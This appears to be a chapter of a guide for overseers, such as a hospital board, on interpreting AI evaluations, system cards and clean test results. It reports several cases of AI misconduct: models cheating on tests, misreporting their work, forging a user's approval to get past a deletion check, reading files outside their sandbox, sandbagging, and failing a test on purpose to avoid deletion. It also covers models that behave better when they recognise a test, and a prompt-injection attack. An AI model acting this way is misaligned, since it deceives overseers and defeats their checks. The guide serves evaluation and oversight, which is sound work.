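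When the agent read the summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it did without them. In half of those runs, it used its questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents without summaries almost never raised self-preservation, which was not one of the 14 planted behaviours.

The agent also misread accurate summaries. The summaries directly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them to please them).

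The readers in this experiment were AI agents, so the success rates do not apply to people. The limits of Petri's scenarios do apply, because no reader can learn from a summary about behaviour that the tests never brought out. It is less certain that people would also ask fewer questions. The agent did so even though reading the summaries used none of its token allowance. A board has more reason to ask fewer, because reading a report takes time it could spend testing.

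People can protect themselves by testing a model before they read its summary. The hospital's panel could question the chatbot, write down what seems odd, and then check the vendor's summary for anything the panel missed. It can also treat each label in the summary as a guess. If the vendor describes the chatbot as "warm", a tester can state a wrong belief about a medicine, which a merely cheerful chatbot will correct but a sycophantic one may not.

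### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after most of its tests had given good results. It withdrew the update within days. The fullest account is OpenAI's review of its own decision, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, recent data, and the model's memory of past chats. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a new reward signal, a score that training teaches a model to raise, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

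OpenAI checked the new version in four ways before release. It ran the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced model designers talked to it at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version.

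The model generally did well on the fixed tests, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to release the update.

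The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was endorsing users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

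The approval scores were a weak check because thumbs-up ratings, which were among the measures in the A/B test, had also helped to shape the update. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice has improved.

A hospital can check for this by having nurses review answers that patients have rated. Suppose patients liked 60 of 100 answers, and the nurses find that 15 of those 60 were too reassuring, compared with 4 of the other 40. A quarter of the answers patients liked would then be unsafe, compared with a tenth of the rest, so a rising satisfaction score would be a reason for concern. The board should also ask whether the vendor trains the chatbot on patients' ratings.

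Lay users in the trial preferred the faulty version, but after the release user feedback helped expose the problem within three days. OpenAI does not separate users' complaints from its internal monitoring, so we can't tell how much the users found by themselves. The number of users may explain part of the difference between the trial and the release. Another likely reason is that flattery is pleasant in a single answer and becomes obvious only over many answers, or when someone else reads them. A board running a trial should therefore collect comments as well as ratings, and ask patients pointed questions, such as whether the chatbot ever changed its advice because they objected.

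The testers' unease turned out to be the best warning OpenAI had. That doesn't show unease is reliable, since nobody has counted how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be sound. In the sandbagging game, the specialists were suspicious of all three sound models. Unease is better used as a reason to run another test before deciding.

If a nurse says that the hospital's chatbot is "too nice", the board can ask her for three examples and turn them into matched pairs. In one version the patient describes a symptom neutrally, and in the other adds that it is surely nothing. If the advice is often less urgent in the second version, the board has a measurement to compare with the vendor's scores. If there is no time for this test, the board can delay the launch.

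After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It said it would publish known limitations with each update, and it planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

OpenAI's later measures go further in some respects. Its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and automatic monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools. The simulation covers realistic work, and the monitoring continues after release. But both are aimed at agents, so they may miss a chatbot that agrees too readily with a frightened patient, because it may use no tools. An overseer who wants to know whether testers'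 unease can now stop a release should ask OpenAI for an example of a release it delayed for this reason.

### How cheating changed a headline figure

Even when a test measures the right thing, the result can depend on a rule for counting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

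METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

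| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

All three estimates come from the same test runs. Leaving out the runs with cheating produced the widest margin because it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

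The same problem can arise with much simpler figures. Suppose the vendor tries the hospital's chatbot in 200 conversations. The chatbot answers the patient's question in 120 and passes the patient to a nurse in 30. In the other 50, the patient gives up. If giving up counts as failure, the success rate is 60 per cent. If the vendor leaves those 50 conversations out, the rate is 120 out of 150, or 80 per cent. If it counts every patient not passed to a nurse as a success, the rate is 85 per cent. The board should ask for the counts and apply the rule that fits its decision. It should also look at the 50 conversations in which the patient gave up, just as a company considering Sol should care about the cheating as much as the time horizon.

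METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected Sol's misbehaviour and shared incidents with METR. It thought the company would likely also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This argument is weaker for a model that hides what it does, because catching clumsy cheating does not prove that OpenAI could catch skilful cheating. METR acknowledges this for future models, writing that a large fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more concerned, and that ordinary tests before release could not settle whether a model had improved or had learned to avoid detection.

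### Reading a note on independence

METR's report on Sol opens with a note on independence, which overseers should read before the findings. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says both sides informally understood that this review was meant to protect confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

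The arrangement with Anthropic was different. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) states that it worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR signed off the final version. The note that METR (2026) published in November with its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 describes the same terms. The sign-off means that METR stands behind the text, but a reader still can't tell what Anthropic changed or removed. The note on Sol at least addresses this.

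An overseer should look in such a note for who paid, who could edit the text, who could stop its publication, and what the company's review changed. The same questions apply to embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company under contracts that may let it redact their reports. A company's right to edit or block a report does not show that the report is biased, but it does mean that unfavourable findings, such as Sol's record rate of detected cheating, deserve more weight than favourable ones, because they remained after a review by the party with the most reason to remove them.

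### A checklist applied to a system card

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. An overseer can understand much of it by asking six questions. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, and comments on the newer card help answer the last two questions.

| Question | Answer for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
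| What did they test? | Seven areas, including security, honesty and dangerous knowledge | Which version will our users get? |
| How often? | Tens of thousands of targeted conversations for the alignment tests alone | How many attempts and how many situations lie behind each percentage? |
| Who tested it? | Mostly Anthropic, with outside partners for some tests | What did only the outsiders find? |
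| With what access? | METR had ten business days of API access and could see the model's reasoning | Which conclusions rely on the company's own data? |
| What did they leave out? | Most products built on the model, and much work by groups of agents | Do we plan to use it in one of these ways? |
| What would have blocked release? | Thresholds stated partly in words, such as replacing rare experts | Which result would have changed the decision? |

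The question about versions matters because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and some of Fable's safeguards pass requests to an older model. In one security test, an automated attacker hid instructions in the material that Fable 5.1 read while writing code, and 9.26 per cent of its attempts succeeded. But the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered 95 per cent of the requests that received a valid response. Anthropic found no successful attack among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Customers may well care most about the combined rate, since they get the same substitution, but it mainly measures Opus 4.8.

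The same test shows why an overseer needs to know both how many attempts succeeded and how many scenarios had at least one success. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded, yet at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. A stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87 per cent of its attempts, and at least once in 38 scenarios. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded only twice in 2,800 attempts. A salesperson could accurately quote this low figure, while a rival could accurately quote the stronger attacker's results. Anthropic adds that the attackers had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, an advantage that real attackers usually lack.

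Some reports give a percentage without the total behind it. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses checked. If the company checked ten million responses, there could be almost 1,000 such cases. In one case, the model needed a user's approval before deleting something, and it got past the check by inventing a quotation in which the user approved.

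In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner testing Fable 5.1 for Anthropic saw the model read files outside the closed environment it was supposed to work in. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because the model did not hide its actions and changed nothing outside the test. But it acknowledges that its own tests missed both this case and the more serious security incidents disclosed earlier, and that external evaluators caught them.

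An outside evaluator can agree with a company without having independently confirmed its conclusions. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 posed a low risk of automating AI research, and reports that METR's findings were consistent with this. METR based its assessment primarily on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, in 10 working days, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 as appropriate. METR's judgement is still valuable, but if Anthropic's scores were wrong, both conclusions could be wrong.

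Omissions are the hardest part of a report for an outsider to judge. To check for them, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of its internal discussions and asked whether a draft of the alignment chapter left out anything important. The model described the draft as accurate but expressed reservations about what Anthropic had chosen to include. For example, the draft covered two worrying observations only in general terms, and its list of blind spots omitted some that staff had identified. Anthropic replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe the two observations. The review revealed omissions that no outside reader could have noticed, but Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided which material it could access.

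Outside critics can find other gaps. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Readers therefore know that the audit scores may be off, but not by how much or in which direction. Overseers without time to read a 200-page system card can look for reviews of it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and for how far readers can verify them, without testing the models.

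The last question in the checklist is often the most revealing. One Anthropic test measures how well a model can run a covert influence campaign against simulated people. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, within the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. The fully trained model refused the tasks. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the scores were near the top of the scale and because success against simulated people may not carry over to real ones. Both reasons are sensible, but they would apply equally to any later model with a high score, so this test could hardly have blocked a release.

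Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the biological tests in the newer card. He agrees with Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the next threshold, but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. A numerical limit can at least show an outsider what a disagreement is about, even if it doesn't settle it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged the model short of a threshold partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development work. According to Mowshowitz, METR has since put the speed-up in AI research at Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed the threshold.

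The hospital board can set its own limit before it sees any scores. It might decide to reject the chatbot if the chatbot tells the patient to wait in more than two of 200 test questions that call for urgent care. The board should also decide beforehand what to do if the result is unclear, for example if the nurses disagree about ten of the answers. Otherwise the vendor may treat an unclear result as a pass.

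## Judging what a clean result proves

Suppose the hospital's panel holds 300 test conversations with the chatbot and finds no dangerous answers. Before relying on this result, the board needs to know how common dangerous answers could still be, and whether the tests resembled real use closely enough for the result to apply to patients.

### What chance alone allows

If a fault appears in a share p of conversations, a single test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

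If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, 300 tests have about a 97 per cent chance (0.9999³⁰⁰) of missing it. A chatbot with that fault and a million conversations a day would fail about 100 times a day.

| How often the fault appears | Caught by 30 tests | By 300 | By 3,000 | By 30,000 | Failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 | 26% | 95% | Almost always | Almost always | 10,000 |
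| Once in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost always | 1,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% | 100 |

Testers rarely know p, so they ask how high it could be after n clean tests. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the board can say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault appears in less than about 1 per cent of conversations like the ones it tested. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take 2,996 clean tests. For 99 per cent confidence, it would take 4,606.

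The confidence figure means that if the true rate were 1 per cent or more, a tester would get 300 clean conversations at most about one time in 20. It is easy to misread as a 5 per cent chance that the chatbot has a hidden fault. Suppose patients' complaints had led the board to think it 50 per cent likely that the chatbot had the one-in-10,000 fault. The clean result should lower that only to about 49 per cent, because a chatbot with the fault would usually pass 300 tests too.

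Whether a limit of 1 per cent is good enough depends on how much people will use the chatbot and how much harm a failure does. If the hospital's chatbot holds 200 conversations a day, a fault that occurs in 1 per cent of conversations would appear about twice a day, and one that occurs in 1 in 10,000 would appear about once every 50 days. The board might accept either rate if the fault is an unhelpful answer, but reject both if the chatbot tells patients to stop taking a vital medicine.

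The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see and that the tests are independent. If reviewers notice only half the failures, 300 tests count as 150, and the limit rises to 2 per cent. If the fault depends on the subject of the question, asking 30 questions ten times each is closer to running 30 tests than 300, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent.

A single failure in n tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one dangerous answer in 300 is compatible with a rate as high as about 1.6 per cent. If the vendor then corrects that answer and the chatbot passes the same 300 questions, the board still needs to test new questions before it can go back to the lower limit, because the vendor may have fixed only the answer that failed.

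### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. Srivastava studies what happens when a model behaves badly only in a context that is rare in tests and common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose makers test it almost entirely on dry roads before somebody in a snowy region buys it.

Suppose one test drive in 10,000 takes place on snow, and the tester makes 1,000 drives. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of them is on snow. Now imagine two cars that are identical except that one is safe everywhere and the other fails on every snowy drive. Without snow, their test records look the same, so the tester has to give both cars the same estimated failure rate. But if a fifth of the buyer's drives are on snow, the true failure rates are zero and 20 per cent, so any estimate is wrong by at least 10 percentage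 points for one of the cars.

Srivastava turns this argument into a theorem. Let ε be the share of tests in which the dangerous context appears, δ its share of real use, m the number of tests, and L how much more often the model fails in that context than elsewhere. For at least one of the two models, the average error of any estimate is at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

With the car's figures, this is about 4.5 percentage points. The theorem guarantees a smaller error than the argument above because it allows for the occasional test on snow and uses a cautious constant.

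The product mε is the expected number of tests that include the dangerous context, which is 0.1 in the example. The chance that the tests miss the context altogether is 37 per cent when mε is 1 and falls to 5 per cent when it is 3, which is the rule of three again. The theorem adds that a low ε puts no limit on δ. A clean result can mean that snow is rare in the tests or that the car handles it well, and the tester can't tell which from the record alone.

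Srivastava's theorems are narrower than the claim in his summary that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk of such a model when mε stays at around one or less. The formula above applies to testers who draw their tests at random. For testers who choose each question based on earlier answers, he proves a minimum error of only (εL / 4) × (1 − mε), or about two thousandths of a percentage point in the example. To show that these testers can also miss a large risk, he has to assume that the context works like a secret password that users can supply but the tester cannot work out.

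The theorems also assume that the faulty model is indistinguishable from a safe one outside the dangerous context. Real faulty models often show signs of their faults in other contexts too. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator agent found several planted habits because they appeared in ordinary answers. Srivastava accepts that he has built a worst case and that his results do not show that typical models behave this way. Still, the AuditBench model that praised only Anthropic's researchers came close to that worst case, since it behaved normally with everyone else.

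The theorem is most worrying for contexts that nobody thinks of, because testers can deliberately test the ones they suspect. If the board learns that many patients at one clinic write in a mixture of two languages, it can make this context a tenth of its tests instead of one in 10,000. About 30 conversations would then give it a 95 per cent chance of meeting the context at least once.

Srivastava also proves that a tool for detecting the context inside the model would allow a good estimate, and he concludes that white-box methods can get round the limit. But his proof gives the white-box evaluator a sample of real use, which the black-box evaluator lacks. Suppose the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, and the evaluator wants to be within five percentage points of the true risk with 95 per cent confidence. By his formula, the evaluator would need about 62,000 samples from real use and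 as many from tests. By a standard formula, counting the failures in about 740 randomly chosen real conversations would give the same accuracy without looking inside the model. The white-box evaluator's advantage in his proof therefore comes largely from seeing real use.

### Checking whether an update changed the behaviour

A clean result also applies only to the version the board tested. Vendors update their models, sometimes without changing the product's name, and a full set of tests takes time. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical test for whether a model still behaves like an approved version. The test needs only black-box access and a way to score each answer from 0 to 1, for example on how insulting it is.

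The test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and sends the same prompts to the old and new versions. After each prompt, the tester multiplies the stake by

1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)

Here φ is a function that a small neural network keeps adjusting, using only earlier prompts, to tell the two versions' scores apart. If the versions behave alike, the two φ terms cancel out on average, so the stake does not tend to grow. If they differ and the network learns how, the stake grows. The tester announces a change when the stake reaches 20, which would happen if it grew by 35 per cent on each of ten batches of prompts.

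If nothing has changed, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. This limit on false alarms holds however often the tester looks at the result and whenever they stop. With an ordinary test such as McNemar's, the limit does not hold if the tester checks after every batch and stops at the first significant result. Richter and colleagues also prove that, if the network learns well enough, the test will eventually detect any change in the scores. The tester can set a tolerance so that trivial changes do not raise an alarm.

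To see how well a test could detect changes in a model's behaviour, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 (the version with 8 billion weights) in stages and scored how toxic its answers were. Within 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the smallest changes almost 80 per cent of the time. It raised false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time on unchanged versions of three models. It also revealed, unexpectedly, that further training on a mixture of tasks that included describing computer code made one version more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

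The guarantee covers false alarms but not misses. An alarm is good evidence that something has changed. If there is no alarm after 300 prompts, the model may still have changed, either too slightly for the test to detect yet or in a way that the score does not measure. Richter and colleagues say that the test is not designed for isolated changes, such as a secret trigger, and that nobody yet has a good way to score some serious faults, such as deception and sandbagging.

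The hospital board can prepare for such a check on the day it approves the chatbot. It should save the chatbot's answers to several hundred patient questions, together with the nurses' scores for how urgent the advice is. Without these answers, the board can compare an update with the old version only if the vendor keeps that version running.

### How often models recognise a test

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the dangerous context is any situation it doesn't recognise as one. Such situations make up very little of the testing but nearly all of real use. Evaluation awareness can therefore produce in practice the situation Srivastava describes in theory.

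Researchers can measure a model's awareness of being tested in several ways. They can show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use, which measures how well it can tell the two apart. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which are signs of spoken awareness. With white-box access, they can also look for unspoken awareness, which leaves signs in the model's activations but not in its reasoning or answers.

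In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in real use and in tests. Separate copies of the model read whole transcripts and judged whether each came from a test. AI monitors checked the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how the developers oversee or grade the model.

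| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Remarks about an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench, a set of programming problems | 100.00% | 0.000% | 29.06% |

The first column shows what the model could work out when asked, and the other two show what it wrote while doing the task. A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily think about being tested or change its behaviour. The copies relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When they mistook real use for a test, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

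Claude models can become better at recognising tests while saying less about it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but revealed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. An overseer who counted only the model's remarks would have thought awareness had fallen.

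The trend differs between models. Anthropic reports that stated awareness of being tested was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. In Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant rates of this awareness, which the model did not always state.

Another document titled *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows that a model can suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic found internal signs of this suspicion in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. It also classified the individual turns in those conversations. The awareness was only internal in 6.5 per cent of turns, only spoken in 0.8 per cent, and both in 0.3 per cent. The signs were unclear in another 9.4 per cent. If the unclear turns are excluded, an overseer who read everything the model wrote would have missed the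 awareness in about six out of seven of the turns where it was present.

The 43 per cent that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.2 comes from a different measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The 43 per cent is the share that scored 6 or more, meaning that the internal signs of awareness were connected to something the model chose to do. On the same measure, cheema reports 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. None of these figures can be compared with the 29 per cent for Mythos Preview, which counted mere suspicion.

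### What models do when they notice

None of these rates shows how much a model's behaviour changes. A direct way to measure that is to compare two versions of a task that differ only in whether they announce the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a comparison, which it calls very tentative, using a programming task that tempts models to cheat. One version added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

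The figures come from one task, which peralice chose because the same line had been the most revealing in earlier work, so they may not hold elsewhere. However, they fit the 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The same experiments show how a nearly clean score can mislead. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's test environments, and it cheated in about 10 per cent of runs overall, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. At first peralice suspected that the grader had wrongly marked those few runs as cheating, because Fable's explanations sounded honest, but on closer inspection found that Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code. Fable also cheated on a standard programming task with known weaknesses.

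The stakes of a test can affect a model's behaviour, as can its awareness of being tested. O'Brien describes a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. OpenAI's o3 worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test. A hospital testing a chatbot is unlikely to include such a threat, but its testers should check that their files and instructions do not reveal what will happen to a model that passes or fails.

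GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how evaluation awareness affects a real clean result. OpenAI gave Astra difficult or impossible tasks to see whether it would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. It did so in 0 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. This is a large improvement, but the upper limit on Astra's true rate depends on the number of cases. It would be about 3 per cent with 100 cases and about 0.3 per cent with 1,000.

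A model's awareness of being tested makes even that limit uncertain. In its written reasoning, Astra mentioned being tested much more often than Sol did, according to Transformer. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. OpenAI still judges Astra better aligned than Sol, based partly on its simulation of internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as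 many flags for serious misbehaviour.

### When awareness makes behaviour worse

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found exceptions in Gemini to the common assumption that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. A model's failure rate in tests may therefore be higher than its failure rate in use. In one of the team's test environments, an AI administrator has to make sure that a clinic's patient records are complete before an audit, but some data are missing and it can pass only by inventing them.

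The team collected Gemini's behaviour in this and 39 similar environments, in a guessing game where it could open the file with the answer, and in a story where blackmail would save it from deletion. An AI judge checked Gemini's unedited reasoning for clear signs that it thought the situation was artificial. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in runs with such signs as it did overall.

Gemini's behaviour depended on which kind of artificial situation it took the scenario to be. It behaved better than usual when it described a trap or a safety test, and worse than usual when it described a puzzle to be won by unconventional means or a simulation where it should play along because nothing was real. Sometimes it mixed the two kinds of reasoning. In one run, it recognised a classic ethics test, then falsified the data anyway and admired the cleverness of the puzzle.

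The team does not claim to have shown that these interpretations caused the behaviour. Gemini might have described a puzzle to justify something it was going to do anyway, although the team thinks this unlikely. The team chose the three sets of environments because Gemini's results in them were striking, and two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, handled them as intended.

Even so, the findings make both good and bad results harder to interpret. A failure in an obviously artificial test may overstate the danger in real use, and a success may understate it. But an overseer should not excuse a model because it seemed to be playing along with the scenario. As the team points out, real situations can look like puzzles too, and a model that falsifies records in a game might do the same in a busy clinic where it can only meet a deadline by cheating.

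### Replaying real conversations

More realistic tests are closer to real use and give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an approach called Deployment Simulation, which takes its tests from real use.

OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and uses software to remove identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and lets the new model write the next reply. AI graders count known kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations with the new model to check its predictions.

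The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the results from real use, though they had improved the method after the model's release. For three earlier models, they made the predictions in retrospect.

Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a prediction in that half would be between about 7 and 15. The method also predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues report that it was right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave, were right in 7 of the 13.

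For GPT-5.4, the much simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories and less accurate in the other nine, and it was no better on the researchers' main measure. Among the 11 categories where behaviour had changed a lot, the simulation was more accurate in 8. Those large changes are the most important to catch when deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows beforehand which categories they will be in.

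Williams and colleagues badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They think the main reason was that the simulation did not reproduce the conditions of real use closely enough. They suspect that most such mismatches arose because they had generated the replies through a different system from the one that serves real users, which they say they have since corrected. The automated audit would have found the same behaviour before release in the simulation of an earlier model, GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from this period, so this success rests on a single case.

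The simulation largely solved the problem of recognisable tests. GPT-5.2 judged 5.12 per cent of the replayed conversations to be tests, almost the same as the 5.38 per cent for real use. Metagaming appeared in 0.076 per cent of replayed conversations and 0.12 per cent of real ones. A model may still hide that it suspects a test, but the simulation gives it few clues.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. With few aids, the imitation fooled an AI judge 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model could use the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past responses, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected if the judge were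 guessing. That result comes from coding work by OpenAI's own staff and may not hold for other kinds of agent.

The method still can't reliably find very rare faults. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. By the formula at the start of this section, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. The simulation also covers only the next reply, so it can miss a fault that develops over a long conversation with the new model. And past conversations may be a poor guide to future ones if the new model has new abilities or attracts new users.

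Outsiders can use a weaker version of this simulation that relies on public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that other researchers gathered between 2023 and 2024. Predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, they identified the better of two models 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For kinds of misalignment that graders usually detect from the model's reasoning, hiding that reasoning raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat contains conversations with older ChatGPT models, so it may be less useful for other companies' products.

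The hospital may have better test messages than those in WildChat. If patients already use an older version of the chatbot and have agreed to this use of their messages, the board can ask the vendor to replay 3,000 recent messages with the new version. If nurses find no dangerous replies, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the rate of such replies. This limit applies to real patients as long as their questions stay much the same, whereas a limit from 3,000 invented questions might not.

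The board can also check the vendor's predictions, as OpenAI checks its own. Suppose the vendor predicts five over-reassuring replies in every 1,000. After a month of use, the nurses read 2,000 randomly chosen replies and find 24 over-reassuring ones instead of the expected 10. If the vendor's rate were right, a sample of that size would almost never contain so many, so the board should stop relying on the vendor's other predictions until it knows what went wrong.

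### Three things to ask about a clean result

The board should start by asking how the tests differed from real use. The vendor can list who wrote the messages, what languages they used, how long the messages were, how many replies each conversation had, and whether the chatbot had the same system prompt and tools that patients will get. Each difference suggests a further test. For example, if the 300 conversations included no patients who mix two languages, the board could add 30 that do. Thirty clean conversations would only put the fault rate for those patients below about 10 per cent, but the original 300 gave no assurance about them.

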